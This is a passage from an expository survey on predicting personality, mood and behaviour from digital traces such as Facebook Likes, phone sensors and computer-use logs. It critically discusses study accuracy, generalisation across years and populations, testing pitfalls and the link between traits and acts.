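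The myPersonality data are no longer available to new researchers. More than 280 people from nearly 150 institutions had registered for access, according to SC Magazine's *Intimate data from 3 million Facebook myPersonality app users left exposed*. In 2018, one academic's login details were found in a public online file. Stillwell and Kosinski stopped sharing the data that April, saying that vetting projects and complying with regulations had become too much work for two people. Facebook banned the app in August for sharing data with only "limited protections in place", according to the BBC's *Facebook bans second Cambridge psychometric quiz app*. Stillwell denied any misuse of the data and called the ban "purely cosmetic", according to KSL's *Facebook bans quiz app, pulls its security app over privacy*.

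Researchers who already had a copy of the data could keep using it. *A prediction-focused approach to personality modeling* analysed data from 397,851 people, downloaded shortly after approval in January 2018. Anyone who asked for the data a few months later couldn't get it, and so can't rerun the analysis to check for errors.

Researchers can collect new samples, but these are much smaller. Marengo and Settanni had to build their own web application and pass a Facebook review, and 2,349 participants shared their Likes. That is enough to test an existing model on new people, but far too few to train one on tens of thousands of pages. Platforms hold the data needed to measure how well models transfer across countries and years, but outsiders mostly cannot check the platforms' findings.

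### Whether language models escape the problem

Zero-shot prompting doesn't require training data from volunteers, so the language model's weights aren't fitted to the users of one quiz app. But the model's training text comes from a particular period and a particular mix of languages and writers, which could also affect how well it works on other platforms, populations and years.

Tests on older and much smaller models found that they did worse on new tweets when their training data was older. *TimeLMs* (2022) tested models on predicting hidden words in tweets. One whose training data ended in early 2020 did up to 13.68% worse on tweets from late 2021. *Dynamic Language Models for Continuously Evolving Content* (2021) trained separate models on different years of tweets and tested them on matching later tweets to one of 16 country hashtags. The model trained on 2016 tweets had an F1 score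 of 0.418, and the one trained on 2017 tweets had 0.561. Neither study inferred traits, and current models have far more text to draw on. But a cue's meaning can change quickly. In the study by Lee and colleagues, "Tesla" was among the words associated with confident guesses about politics, and the brand's political associations have shifted a great deal since Elon Musk began to campaign for Donald Trump in 2024. A model trained mostly on earlier text could misread a new post about the car.

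Evidence on language is indirect too. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) measured how well models tailor text to particular groups and platforms. Every model did best in English, with German next and Estonian last. Writing for a group is a different task from recognising its members, though both depend on how much text by and about the group the model was trained on.

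The closest test of accuracy across groups is *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), in which models with web access guessed the attributes of social media users. GPT-based models were less accurate at inferring women's age and socioeconomic status than men's, and one small Llama model never classified an account as female. The direction of political bias differed between two OpenAI models, with GPT-4o less accurate about conservatives' politics and o3 less accurate about liberals'.

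The models also guessed politics about as well for suspended accounts, whose posts they couldn't read, as for active ones. The researchers infer that the models relied largely on user names and visual cues. What a name suggests about a person depends heavily on the country, so a model that relies on names would probably do worse on users from countries whose names are rare in its training data.

None of the zero-shot models in *Mind Reading or Misreading?* beat the strongest older system. This comparison favours the older systems if, as is usual, they were trained on text from the same collections used to test them. A fairer comparison would train them on one collection, such as student essays, and test both kinds of model on another, such as Facebook updates. *LEX-EC* notes that language models' accuracy also varies with the type of text. Providers often replace their models, so accuracy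 measured on one version may not hold for the next.

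## Mood, stress and depression from phones and wearables

A phone or fitness tracker records what its owner does even if they never post or Like anything. Researchers call collecting such data *passive sensing* and use it mostly to estimate states, such as stress, mood and depressive symptoms over the past week or two. These models, like those trained on Likes or posts, are less accurate for people and years not in their training data. Many early ones also seemed more accurate than they were because researchers tested them incorrectly.

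### From sensor signals to features and labels

Phones record location, screen use, calls and nearby Bluetooth devices, and wearables add steps, sleep and pulse. Software turns these readings into features because the raw data mean little on their own. In *Mobile Phone Sensor Correlates of Depressive Symptom Severity in Daily-Life Behavior*, Saeb, Zhang and colleagues (2015) logged each participant's location every five minutes. They discarded readings taken while the person was moving and grouped the rest into places with a radius of up to 500 metres. They defined "home" as the place where the person spent the most time between midnight and 6 a.m., a rule that would fail for night-shift workers.

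From these places they calculated several features:

- *Home stay* is the share of time a person spends at home.
- *Circadian movement* is higher when a person's movements follow a regular 24-hour rhythm, such as leaving for work and returning at the same times each day.
- *Entropy* measures how evenly a person divides their time between places.

The formula for entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of time spent at place i. Someone who spends 80% of their time at home and 20% at work has an entropy of 0.50, while an even split gives 0.69. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of places gives *normalised entropy*, which is 0.72 for the 80/20 split and 1 for the even split.

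The labels come from questionnaires. The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, gives a score from 0 to 27, and researchers usually count 5 or more as at least mild symptoms. Studies that follow changes over time use shorter forms that people can answer every week. In *GLOBEM Dataset*, for example, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected sensor data around the clock for ten weeks a year but only about 12 depression scores per person. They paired each score with the previous 28 days of features, so the model had a lot of sensor data but few scores to learn from.

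The sensor data also have gaps. Xu and colleagues lacked about 14.5% of the location data because of flat batteries, lost transfers and withdrawn permissions. *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions*, a systematic review, describes a study of people with schizophrenia in which the completeness of the sensor data and the timing of survey answers were associated with later symptom scores. A model could use such gaps to help predict symptoms, but this cue might disappear if the app became more reliable.

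### Personality from phone logs

Phone data averaged over time can also provide evidence about traits. In *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, Stachl, Au and colleagues (2020) logged the phones of 624 volunteers in Germany for 30 days. The volunteers, whose average age was 23.6, had filled in a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. An app recorded about 25 million events, including calls, app use, music and battery charging, but not the content of messages. The researchers summarized each person's month as 1,821 features and tested their models by cross-validation.

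Predictions from phone logs correlated with self-reports at 0.37 for extraversion, 0.31 for conscientiousness, 0.29 for openness and 0.05 for agreeableness. Emotional stability was not predictable, although one of its narrower traits, self-consciousness, reached 0.32. The abstract's figures of 0.37 for broad traits and 0.40 for narrow ones are for the best-predicted trait of each kind, extraversion and sociableness. Phone logs therefore predict some traits about as well as Likes do, and others barely or not at all.

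The most informative features were related to personality in intuitive ways. Extraverts made more calls, especially at night, and conscientious people started and stopped using their phones earlier. Movement between places added nothing to the personality predictions, even though most research on depression and phones has relied on it.

### Differences between people and changes within a person

Suppose Eva rates her stress at 2, 3 and 4 in three successive weeks, and Finn rates his at 6, 7 and 8. Their averages are 3 and 7. About 86% of the variance in the six scores is *between-person*, which means it comes from the difference between these averages. The other 14% is *within-person*, which means it comes from each person's scores varying around their own average. A model that identifies each person and always predicts their average explains 86% of the variance, but its predictions don't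 show whether Eva is having a bad week. A doctor watching for a relapse needs to know that, and so does an advertiser who wants to reach people when they are low.

Changes within a person are harder to predict than differences between people, partly because questionnaire error makes up a larger share of their measured variance. Suppose 60% of the variance in a weekly score comes from stable differences between people, 25% from real changes within a person and 15% from random error. Averaging ten weeks' scores removes most of the error, so a perfect predictor of people's usual levels could reach a correlation of about 0.97 with the averages. Week-to-week changes can't be averaged this way. Error makes up 15 of the 40 points of within-person variance, which limits even a perfect predictor of real changes to a correlation of about 0.79.

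The same behaviour can mean different things for different people. *Evaluation of Changes in Depression, Anxiety, and Social Anxiety*, a study of people with elevated depressive symptoms, gives the example of shopping, which one person may like and another detest. In this study, changes in movement were modestly related to later changes in depression, while the types of places people visited were less consistently related.

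How much of the variation lies within people depends on the measure. Broad HEXACO questionnaire scores have a typical retest correlation of 0.88 over two weeks, but these questionnaires ask what people are generally like. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) estimated that 72–74% of the variation in psychological scores derived from Reddit posts lies within people. For each of 1,667 users, they took three posts from three different Reddit communities and had GPT-4o answer questionnaires as the author of each post would. The questionnaires covered 26 scales, including the Big Five, values and attitudes to risk. GPT-4o based its answers on features of the post, which the researchers extracted once by counting words from fixed lists and once with a language model.

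Their subtitle is "State Beats Trait", but the within-person share includes measurement error, which seems large. Scores from the two feature-extraction methods correlated only 0.06 on the same scale. Harry and colleagues emphasise that the pattern of all 26 scores within a post agreed much better, at 0.71. That agreement could reflect the scales' different ranges and typical values, which would be similar for every post.

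The between-person share of 26–28% may also be mostly an artefact. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that random error inflates it, because the variance of users' average scores includes sampling error. If they did not correct for this, scores with no stable differences between users would still give a share of 25%. The averages of three random scores have a third of the variance of single scores, and ⅓ / (⅓ + 1) = ¼. With word lists, the share was between 25% and 27% for all 26 scales. With 1,667 users, pure noise would be about as consistent, although the researchers argue that such consistency rules it out.

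Some of the within-person variation is real. Both methods found signs of higher neuroticism in posts to a community about suicide, and of more concern with achievement and security in posts about personal finance. The study therefore supports the claim that one post is a poor guide to a person's traits, but it can't show how much of the difference between posts comes from changes in the person's state.

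### Location and depression

StudentLife, a 2014 study of 48 students over ten weeks, started much of this research. According to *PULSE* (2026), StudentLife linked passively sensed behaviour to depression, stress and academic performance. In 2015, Saeb and colleagues published a two-week study of 40 American adults from the general community, 18 of whom had usable location data. Circadian movement correlated −0.63 with PHQ-9 scores, so people with less regular movements tended to have more depressive symptoms. Normalised entropy correlated −0.58 with the scores, and a model using that feature alone distinguished people who had symptoms from those who didn't with 86.5% accuracy.

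With 18 people, a measured correlation of −0.63 could reflect a true correlation from about −0.23 to −0.85. *The relationship between mobile phone location sensor data and depressive symptom severity* (Saeb, Lattie and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up using the StudentLife data, found similar but weaker correlations, between −0.43 and −0.46.

The links were much weaker in a larger and more varied sample. Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, applied the same procedure to 57 students on one campus and to 5,262 users of the same mood-tracking app across the United States. The task was to distinguish people with at least mild depressive symptoms from people with none.

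| Information used | AUC, 57 students | AUC, 5,262 US users |
|---|---|---|
| Movement between places | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Step counts | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Demographics | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Everything together | 0.72 | 0.60 |

In the national sample, movement was slightly less informative than demographics. Müller and colleagues tested whether students were easier to classify because they have similar timetables. A week spent mostly at home is unusual for a student but normal for a retired person or someone who works from home. Separate models trained on narrower groups, such as people of the same age and gender, had an average AUC of only 0.52, and no group exceeded 0.65. Grouping people by how they moved didn't help either, nor did keeping only those with the most location data. The study doesn't show why the students were easier to classify.

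Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues (2024), in *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms*, pooled 19 studies with 2,930 participants. Depressive symptoms correlated −0.25 with distance travelled, −0.17 with normalised entropy and 0.10 with time at home. By the median-split formula, distance would place about 58 people in 100 on the correct side of the median for symptoms, and time at home about 53. These figures may be too high, because smaller studies reported stronger links for most features, which suggests that small studies with weak results often went unpublished.

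Terhorst and colleagues could not pool results on changes within people, because only three studies measured them and each used a different method. The largest, with 290 people, found stronger correlations within people than between them. Following one person over time may therefore reveal more than comparing people, but there is little evidence for this.

### Tests across years and institutions

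Xu and colleagues tested how well depression models transfer by repeating one study at the University of Washington every spring from 2018 to 2021. The 497 students who took part, some in several years, gave 705 person-years of data. The researchers rebuilt 18 published algorithms, half designed for depression and half for coping with differences between datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

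| Method | Later weeks of the same people | A year left out of training | Same people in another year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rules | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Separate model for each sensor, combined | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Reorder | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Comparison with similar users | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Location and screen use | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The method that did best on later weeks of data from the same people was no better than guessing on data from a new year. Reorder, which Xu and colleagues developed, transferred best. It learns general patterns in behaviour by first training to put shuffled sequences back in order. Xu and colleagues still call its performance far from good enough for practical use.

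The data differed unusually from year to year. The COVID-19 lockdown began just before the 2020 study, and students' daily steps fell by nearly half. A small model could identify which year a student's data came from 91% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Still, in all four years, students with more symptoms slept less and unlocked their phones more at night, though even the strongest of these correlations were only slightly above 0.1. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) used the same data to look for such lasting markers, including reduced movement and irregular sleep.

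An earlier benchmark, *GLOBEM*, compared data from more than 500 people at two institutions over two years. *PULSE* describes many of the GLOBEM project's results across datasets as near chance, and says that training on several datasets together has helped only sometimes.

### Recognising the person instead of the mood

Xu and colleagues also trained a simple model to identify people from a day of their sensor data. Given 50 days from each of 705 person-years, it matched 46% of the remaining days to the right person-year, compared with 0.14% for guessing. People's routines are distinctive, which threatens privacy and can invalidate a test of a mood model.

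Suppose 20 people each wear a tracker for 50 days and report every evening whether their mood was low. Ten of them report low mood on 45 days and the other ten on 5. Each person has a characteristic bedtime and step count, so they can be identified from their sensor data, but bedtimes and steps have nothing to do with mood.

In *record-wise* testing, the researchers shuffle all 1,000 days and hold out 100 of them, which leaves an average of 45 days from each person in the training data. The model in effect learns that a bedtime of 1:10 a.m. with 4,000 steps identifies participant 7, whose mood is usually low, so it predicts low mood for participant 7's held-out days. Its predictions are right about 90% of the time, although the sensor data contain no information about mood. They are wrong on every day when someone's mood differed from their usual one, which are the days a monitoring app is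 meant to detect.

In *person-wise* testing, the researchers train the model on 18 people and test it on all the days of the other two. The model can't recognise people it wasn't trained on, and its accuracy falls to about 50%. This is the relevant figure for anyone who wants to use the model on new people.

Record-wise testing can mislead even when the model recognises people only some of the time. If it recognised them on 46% of days and guessed at random on the rest, its accuracy would still be about 68%.

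In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) trained a model on phone recordings of 30 people to distinguish sitting, standing, lying down, walking and climbing stairs. Record-wise testing gave an error of about 2%, even with data from only two people. Person-wise testing gave 27% with two people and 7–9% with all 30. In simulated data, person-wise estimates were close to the model's true error on new people, while record-wise estimates were far too low, especially when the model had few participants to tell apart.

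They then reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearables to predict clinical outcomes for new patients, of which 28 (45%) had used record-wise testing. Among the 47 papers whose accuracy they could extract, the median error was 5.6% with record-wise testing and 13.0% with person-wise testing. The papers studied different conditions, so the testing method may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is in the direction the simulation predicts. Other researchers cited both kinds of paper about equally often.

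Person-wise testing doesn't remove every confound. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (2017), Max Little, a mathematician who reviewed Saeb et al.'s paper, gives the example of a dataset in which all the healthy people are younger than the patients. A model could detect age instead of illness and still pass a person-wise test. Little also argues that when the sample is small and varied, leaving out whole people can make a model look worse than it is, because the training data then lack examples of people like the one left out. He suggests running both tests and treating a large difference between them as a warning that the model may be recognising individuals. This is sensible advice for researchers, but a reader who sees only a record-wise figure can't correct it.

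### Models for everyone and models for one person

Testing a model on data from the person it was trained on is legitimate if the model will only be used for that person. Saeb and colleagues distinguish *global* models, which must work for people whose data was not used in training, from *personal* models, which use a person's past data to predict their future.

A global model needs labelled data from many people who resemble its future users. It can then give an estimate for a new user once it has a few weeks of their sensor data. Researchers should test it on people whose data were not used in training, and preferably on an institution or year that was also left out.

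A personal model needs its one user to keep supplying labels over a long period. Twelve weekly scores are too few to estimate dozens of weights, and if the user's mood stays good throughout, the model has no bad weeks to learn from. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer of Saeb and colleagues' paper, recommends testing such models on later measurements. The model should also beat a simple forecast that the person will feel as they usually do. In the example above, that forecast is right 90% of the time, so a personal model with 88% accuracy would do worse than a forecast that needs no sensors.

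Several methods fall between these two. Researchers can express each feature relative to a person's own median, which needs no mood labels from that person. *OAK-Mind* (2026) describes methods that group people whose movements relate to depression in similar ways, and others that borrow information from people who behave alike. The latter resemble the "similar users" method in the table, which reached 0.60 on later weeks of the same people but only 0.50 on a new year. *PULSE* cites a study in which general models inferred mood poorly across countries, while models personalised within a country did much better.

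The difference matters for privacy because a company can run a global model on people who have never answered a question about their mood. But global models have transferred worst, and a personal model needs the user's cooperation or some other regular record of how they feel, such as what they tell a chatbot.

### Larger models and language models

Some recent work tries to improve transfer by using far more data. *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025) presents a foundation model, a large model trained on general data that researchers can adapt to many tasks. It was trained on tens of millions of participant-weeks of behaviour recorded by wearables, compared with the 705 ten-week records in Xu and colleagues' data. Combining it with an existing model of pulse signals improved the detection of health conditions on most tasks. Training on this much data should reduce the dependence on one campus or year,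 but better detection of health conditions does not show that the model can follow one person's mood.

Other studies use language models. *OAK-Mind*, from November 2026, has several language-model agents infer changes in mental health from sensor data without training on labelled examples. *TimeSRL* (2026) instead tunes language models by reinforcement learning so that what they learn about behaviour carries over to new data. Language models are attractive because their general knowledge, for example that depressed people often sleep badly and go out less, doesn't come from one group of students. However, these links are weak in sensor data, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.25, and a better model can't recover information the sensors never recorded. Language models may help more when sensor data is combined with what people write or say.

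Clinical research still relies on small samples. One study in *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions* had 16 participants. Another covered only stable outpatients, who may differ from people in crisis.

### What the accuracies mean for a rare condition

In most of these studies, a "case" is anyone with at least mild symptoms. Half of the 28 participants in the 2015 study by Saeb and colleagues were cases, as were 40–47% of the survey responses in Xu and colleagues' data. Depressive disorders are much rarer. Terhorst and colleagues give a global prevalence of 4.4%, and the highest 12-month estimate for major depression that Saeb and colleagues cite is 10.3%.

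The table gives the positive predictive values implied by the AUCs from Müller and colleagues at these base rates. The calculation uses the same normal-curve assumption as before and a cut-off that detects half of the people with the disorder.

| Model | Base rate 4.4% | Base rate 10.3% |
|---|---|---|
| AUC 0.82, as for the students | 19% | 37% |
| AUC 0.57, as for the US sample | 5% | 13% |

With an AUC of 0.57, picking people at random would find nearly as many cases as using the model. The results could be better for a disorder, which is more severe than mild symptoms and may be easier to detect, but these studies did not test that. The 86.5% accuracy from 2015 would also be less impressive in the general population, where 4.4% of people have the disorder. If a model correctly classified 86.5% of people with the disorder and 86.5% of people without it, about three out of four people it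 flagged would not have it.

Müller and colleagues warn that a missed case may discourage someone from seeking a diagnosis, and that a false alarm uses up scarce treatment. Repeated monitoring produces more false alarms. Even with the AUC of 0.82 for students, the cut-off in the table wrongly flags about 10% of healthy people at each check. If an app checked its users every week and its errors fell at random, a healthy user would receive about five false alarms a year. If the errors came from stable habits, the same tenth of healthy users, perhaps those who rarely go out, would be flagged every week.

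## How far personality predicts what a person does

Companies and governments mostly want to know people's traits so they can predict what people will do, such as buy a product, keep a promise or leave a job. Most accuracy figures for trait estimates measure agreement with questionnaire answers. How well the estimates predict behaviour also depends on how strongly the traits are related to behaviour, which psychologists have argued about since the 1960s.

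### The person–situation debate

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed studies that compared personality questionnaires with other kinds of evidence, such as observed behaviour. He found correlations persistently between 0.20 and 0.30, and called a correlation of this size the "personality coefficient". *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009) quotes Mischel on this and notes that the psychologist Richard Nisbett later raised the upper limit to 0.40.

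Mischel also doubted that people behave consistently. Researchers had assumed that a trait would produce a stable ranking, so that the most sociable child in one setting would be among the most sociable in others. *Integrative Science of the Person* (2003), Mischel's later review of the dispute, describes how Theodore Newcomb tested this in the 1920s with daily records of behaviour, such as how much of the time a boy talked during meals. The average correlation across situations was only about 0.14. Mischel concluded that researchers had looked for the wrong kind of consistency, and came to describe people by "if … then" patterns. Someone might be reliably unsociable at work but reliably very sociable at home.

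Defenders of traits replied that the correlations were not as small as they sounded. In 1983, Funder and Ozer converted the results of famous experiments on how situations affect behavior into correlations, and got values of a similar size. Anyone who dismisses personality as unimportant because of a correlation of 0.40 would therefore have to dismiss those situations too. Funder adds that 0.40 may be near the highest value possible when an act has several causes. For example, if ten independent and equally strong causes fully determined an act, each would correlate with it at only √(1/10), or about 0.32.

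Funder also says that correlations of this size allow correct yes-or-no predictions 65–70% of the time. That range comes from the binomial effect size display, and the median-split formula gives only 60–63%.

Whole trait theory, developed from the psychologist William Fleeson's work, helps reconcile the two sides. It treats a trait as the distribution of a person's states, so one hour of behaviour can be a poor guide to the next even though the average over many hours is stable. Funder cites evidence from Fournier and colleagues that fits this account. People's general tendencies had a stability of about 0.80, but their individual patterns across situations had a stability of only about 0.30. "If … then" patterns therefore exist, but they are hard to measure well enough to use for prediction.

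### What averaging over occasions changes

In 1979 the psychologist Seymour Epstein argued that researchers had been comparing traits with single acts, and that a person's average behavior over many occasions should be much more predictable.

Suppose a trait correlates *r* with each of *n* acts, and the acts correlate *r̄* with each other. Put the trait and every act on a scale with a variance of 1. The covariance of the trait with the sum of the acts is then n × r, and the variance of the sum is n + n(n − 1) × r̄. Dividing the covariance by the square root of that variance gives

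correlation with the average = r × √n / √(1 + (n − 1) × r̄)

The table uses a correlation of 0.30 between the trait and one act, and 0.20 between acts on different occasions.

| Number of acts averaged | Correlation with the trait | Share placed on the correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 20 | 0.61 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.66 | 73% |
| Unlimited | 0.67 | 73% |

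Suppose these figures describe extraversion and speaking up in meetings. A manager could use Ivan's extraversion to predict how much he will talk over the next 20 meetings, with a correlation of 0.61. For whether he will speak on Thursday, the correlation would still be only 0.30, because averaging over many meetings doesn't make the trait a better predictor of what he does in any one of them.

Measuring a trait better would do little to improve predictions of a single act. If acts on different occasions correlate 0.20, a disposition that affects them all equally can correlate at most √0.20, or 0.45, with any one of them. Even perfect knowledge of that disposition would put only about 65 people in 100 on the correct side of the median for a single act. What someone does in a meeting, for example, also depends on the agenda, who else is in the room and how the person slept, so a better prediction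 needs information about the occasion.

### Life outcomes

Traits should predict divorce, careers and health better than they predict single acts, because these outcomes depend on many acts over many years. But the outcomes also have many other causes. *The Power of Personality* (Roberts, Kuncel and colleagues, 2007) compared traits with socioeconomic status and cognitive ability as predictors of mortality, divorce and occupational attainment, and found that the effects of traits were indistinguishable in size from those of the other two.

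That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because social class and ability also predict some of these outcomes only weakly. The average correlations with mortality were all below 0.10, and those with divorce below 0.20. A prediction based on a correlation of 0.10 puts only 53 people in 100 on the correct side of the median, so it is almost useless for judging how long one person will live.

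The links between personality traits and life outcomes have mostly held up in replication. In a 2019 paper, Christopher Soto, a psychologist at Colby College, retested 78 published links between the Big Five and life outcomes. About 87% were statistically significant in the expected direction, and the effects were typically 77% as strong as the originals, which would reduce a published correlation of 0.30 to 0.23. Soto says the results give grounds for "cautious optimism" (Association for Psychological Science, *Most Links Between Personality Traits and Life Outcomes Are Replicable, Study Shows*). Soto (2021) found that most of the links also hold across gender, age and ethnic group.

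Soto's tests asked people in online surveys to report both their traits and their outcomes at one point in time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Replicability Project Bolsters Research Correlating Personality Traits and Life Outcomes*, the effects tended to be larger where the original study had also relied on self-reported outcomes. This is a reason for caution, since people who describe themselves favourably on a personality questionnaire may also describe their marriage favourably.

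*Can Personality Traits and Intelligence Compensate for Background Disadvantage?* (Damian, Su and colleagues) examined the education, income and occupational prestige of about 81,000 American high school students 11 years later. Personality traits and intelligence predicted all three, even after accounting for parents' socioeconomic status. A difference of one standard deviation in a trait or in intelligence was associated with at most about eight more months of education and about $4,200 more income a year.

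According to Borghans (2016), grades and achievement tests predict outcomes better than IQ does because both capture aspects of personality as well as ability. Grades also sum up years of behaviour in homework, attendance and examinations, so they benefit from averaging in the way Epstein described, and nobody has to estimate conscientiousness to use them.

### Multiplying the two steps

Predicting an act from inferred personality takes two steps, from the footprint to the trait and from the trait to the act. Suppose an events company estimates extraversion from Likes, and its estimates correlate 0.40 with questionnaire scores. Extraversion in turn correlates 0.30 with accepting an invitation to a party. If Likes are related to accepting only through extraversion, the correlation between the company's estimate and the act is the product of the two:

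0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12

This correctly places about 54 people in 100 above or below the median. Predicting the average response to 20 invitations would raise the correlation to 0.40 × 0.61, or about 0.24.

The figure of 0.12 is slightly too low because both correlations involve a questionnaire that measures personality with some error. Correcting both with Spearman's formula, using a reliability of 0.80, raises the product only to 0.15.

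The assumption that the footprint predicts the act only through the trait matters much more. If the footprint contains other information about the act, then even with correlations of 0.40 and 0.30, the correlation between footprint and act could mathematically be anywhere from −0.75 to 0.99. Someone who has Liked the organiser's page and went to the last three parties will probably accept, whether or not they are extraverted. This may also be why the trait scores that Youyou and colleagues derived from Likes predicted substance use better than self-ratings did.

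Reducing a footprint to five trait scores throws such information away. A shop that knows a customer has bought running shoes every spring for five years would gain little from an estimate of her conscientiousness. Funder points out that predictors generally become more accurate but explain less as they get closer to the behavior being predicted. Saying that Mary dominates business meetings because she tends to dominate business meetings doesn't help us understand her. This is a serious objection in psychology, but a company that only wants to know what Mary will do next doesn't need an explanation.

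Broad traits still have one advantage in that they apply to situations where the person has no record. Knowing how extraverted Mary is helps a little in predicting how she will behave at her first party in a new city.

### Models that keep traits in the middle

Some recent models are designed to strengthen the link between traits and acts. *Decoding the Human Factor* (2026) trains a language model to predict how a person will respond to a strategic dilemma from a profile of psychological measures and a description of the dilemma, including its stakes and time pressure. Including the situation takes account of Mischel's criticism, but the responses are multiple-choice answers to written scenarios.

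The same problem limits Chiron, a language model that Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) present in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. They trained it both to estimate 109 psychological characteristics and to predict answers withheld from a person's record. Its average accuracy across 29 areas was 50.4%, compared with 39.3–41.8% for leading general-purpose models. Ye and colleagues call the withheld answers behavioural decisions, but most come from questionnaires. For example, one question is how justifiable it is to cheat on taxes, and a person's answer may differ from what they do on their tax return.

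Funder complained in 2009 that psychologists too often counted check marks on a page as behaviour, and warned that the field was setting itself up for "a second Mischel". Predicting someone's questionnaire answers from their other answers is also easier than predicting what they do, because the same answering habits affect both sets of answers.

### Predicting acts from past acts

Several studies from 2026 compare a person's record with a description of the person. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could predict the exact next action of 15 people shopping on Amazon. One prompt included a profile based on interviews, demographics and personality scores, and another included a profile that a model wrote from the shopper's recorded clicks and searches.

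| Information about the shopper | Exact next action, Claude Opus 4.6 | Exact next action, Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 9.1% |
| Interviews, demographics and personality | 17.1% | 8.8% |
| Profile written from behaviour | 25.7% | 11.8% |

The interview profile gave slightly worse results than no profile. The behavioural profile helped, even though it was a poor source of personality estimates. In a test on 46 people, Big Five estimates drawn from such profiles correlated only about 0.10 with self-reports on average, with a confidence interval that included zero. The clicks apparently helped by providing useful information other than the traits.

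Chen and colleagues warn that the behavioural profile may have scored highest partly because it describes specific episodes, which suits the task better than abstract summaries. A larger problem may be that the profiles drew on the sessions being predicted, which would make 25.7% too high an estimate for new sessions. They held some sessions back when writing the profiles for a separate test on product categories, but they describe no such step here.

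*BehaviorBench* (2026) suggests that the best form of a person's record depends on what is being predicted. Averaged across models, a written profile worked best for predicting the person's beliefs. Models predicted the direction and size of the next trade better from the concrete recent history than from a profile.

People's past choices also seem to be more useful for prediction than the preferences they report. In *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada et al., 2026), 19 computer science researchers used an AI research assistant for five weeks. The assistant proposed ways to improve each report, such as adding a section on datasets, and the researchers ticked the ones they wanted. Language models that saw examples of everybody's choices predicted new choices only slightly better than chance. Predictions improved most when GPT-5 saw the full history of a person's own choices, and self-reported preferences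 helped less. When asked about earlier proposals again, some participants disagreed with their past selections because their goals had changed. Such changes limit how accurate any predictor can be, just as a low retest correlation limits predictions of questionnaire scores.

Past choices can mislead when the situation changes. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used records of 42 students at a Chinese university who played a repeated game with five chatbots, each instructed to display one Big Five trait strongly. In every round, the student could talk to the chatbot and then chose whether to cooperate or betray it for a higher payoff. Eight language models then predicted the students' choices.

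The models distinguished cooperation from betrayal with an AUC of 0.80 using only earlier decisions and 0.70 using only conversations. Adding the conversations to the decisions brought no detectable gain. Almost every student who announced a choice promised to cooperate, but students broke more than a quarter of those promises moments later. The models overestimated how often students would keep their promises. When students announced a choice they hadn't yet made in that game, the models put the chance that they would keep their word at 69%, but the students did so only 40% of the time.

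The students cooperated in 70.6% of rounds with the agreeable chatbot and 54.5% with the extraverted one. The models predicted 64.5% and 63.1%. The models had learned roughly how cooperative the students were overall, but not how much their cooperation depended on the partner, which is close to Mischel's original complaint about trait research.

### Records of phone and computer use

A phone or computer holds a far more detailed record than a shop or a game does. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn such records into statements about the user, each with a confidence rating, rather than into trait scores. Eighteen people judged statements drawn from their own email to be 76% accurate on average, and five people judged statements drawn from their screens to be 79% accurate.

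Some statements, such as one that the user knows investing carries risk, would be true of most adults, so part of the 76% may not reflect knowledge of the individual. The model also inferred one participant's interests from a phishing email. But other statements were uncomfortably specific. The model inferred that one participant was unhappy with their job, and the participant marked this as correct.

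*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* tests whether a record of a person's phone use predicts what they do next. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) used screenshots taken from 20 people's phones over four weeks, covering about 1,800 hours of use. A model converted the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. The researchers then trained a separate small model, LongNAP, on each person's first two weeks and tested it on the fourth.

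LongNAP predicts a person's next 8 actions from their last 16. It first writes a short guess about what the person is doing, uses the guess to search its notes on that person's past behaviour, and then makes its prediction. During training, another language model scored each prediction from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched what the person did, and LongNAP learned to raise that score.

LongNAP's average score on the test week was 0.38, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative, a larger general-purpose model that also saw examples from the person's past. About 17% of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5, which roughly means they got the main activity right but missed some details. Among the tenth of cases where the model was most confident, 26% scored that high.

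These numbers aren't comparable with correlations, and the action descriptions they rest on contain errors. But they show that a detailed record helps predict what a person does next, and that some people are easier to predict than others. Individual averages ranged from 0.30 to 0.46, and one of the two highest belonged to someone who used the phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys.

For five of the participants, Shaikh and colleagues also tested a model trained only on other people's data, though it could still search notes on each participant's past. It averaged about 0.26, compared with 0.38 for models trained on those five people's own data. As with mood, a company can predict someone much better if it has already watched that person for weeks.

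Each described action lasted about 15 seconds, so the model was predicting roughly the next two minutes. Four weeks of phone use include hundreds of examples of what someone does after opening their email, but perhaps none of what they do when offered a job in another city. To predict a rare decision like that, a company might have to rely on indirect evidence, such as job searches, or on personality traits, which correlate only weakly with single choices.

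## Simulating a specific person with a language model

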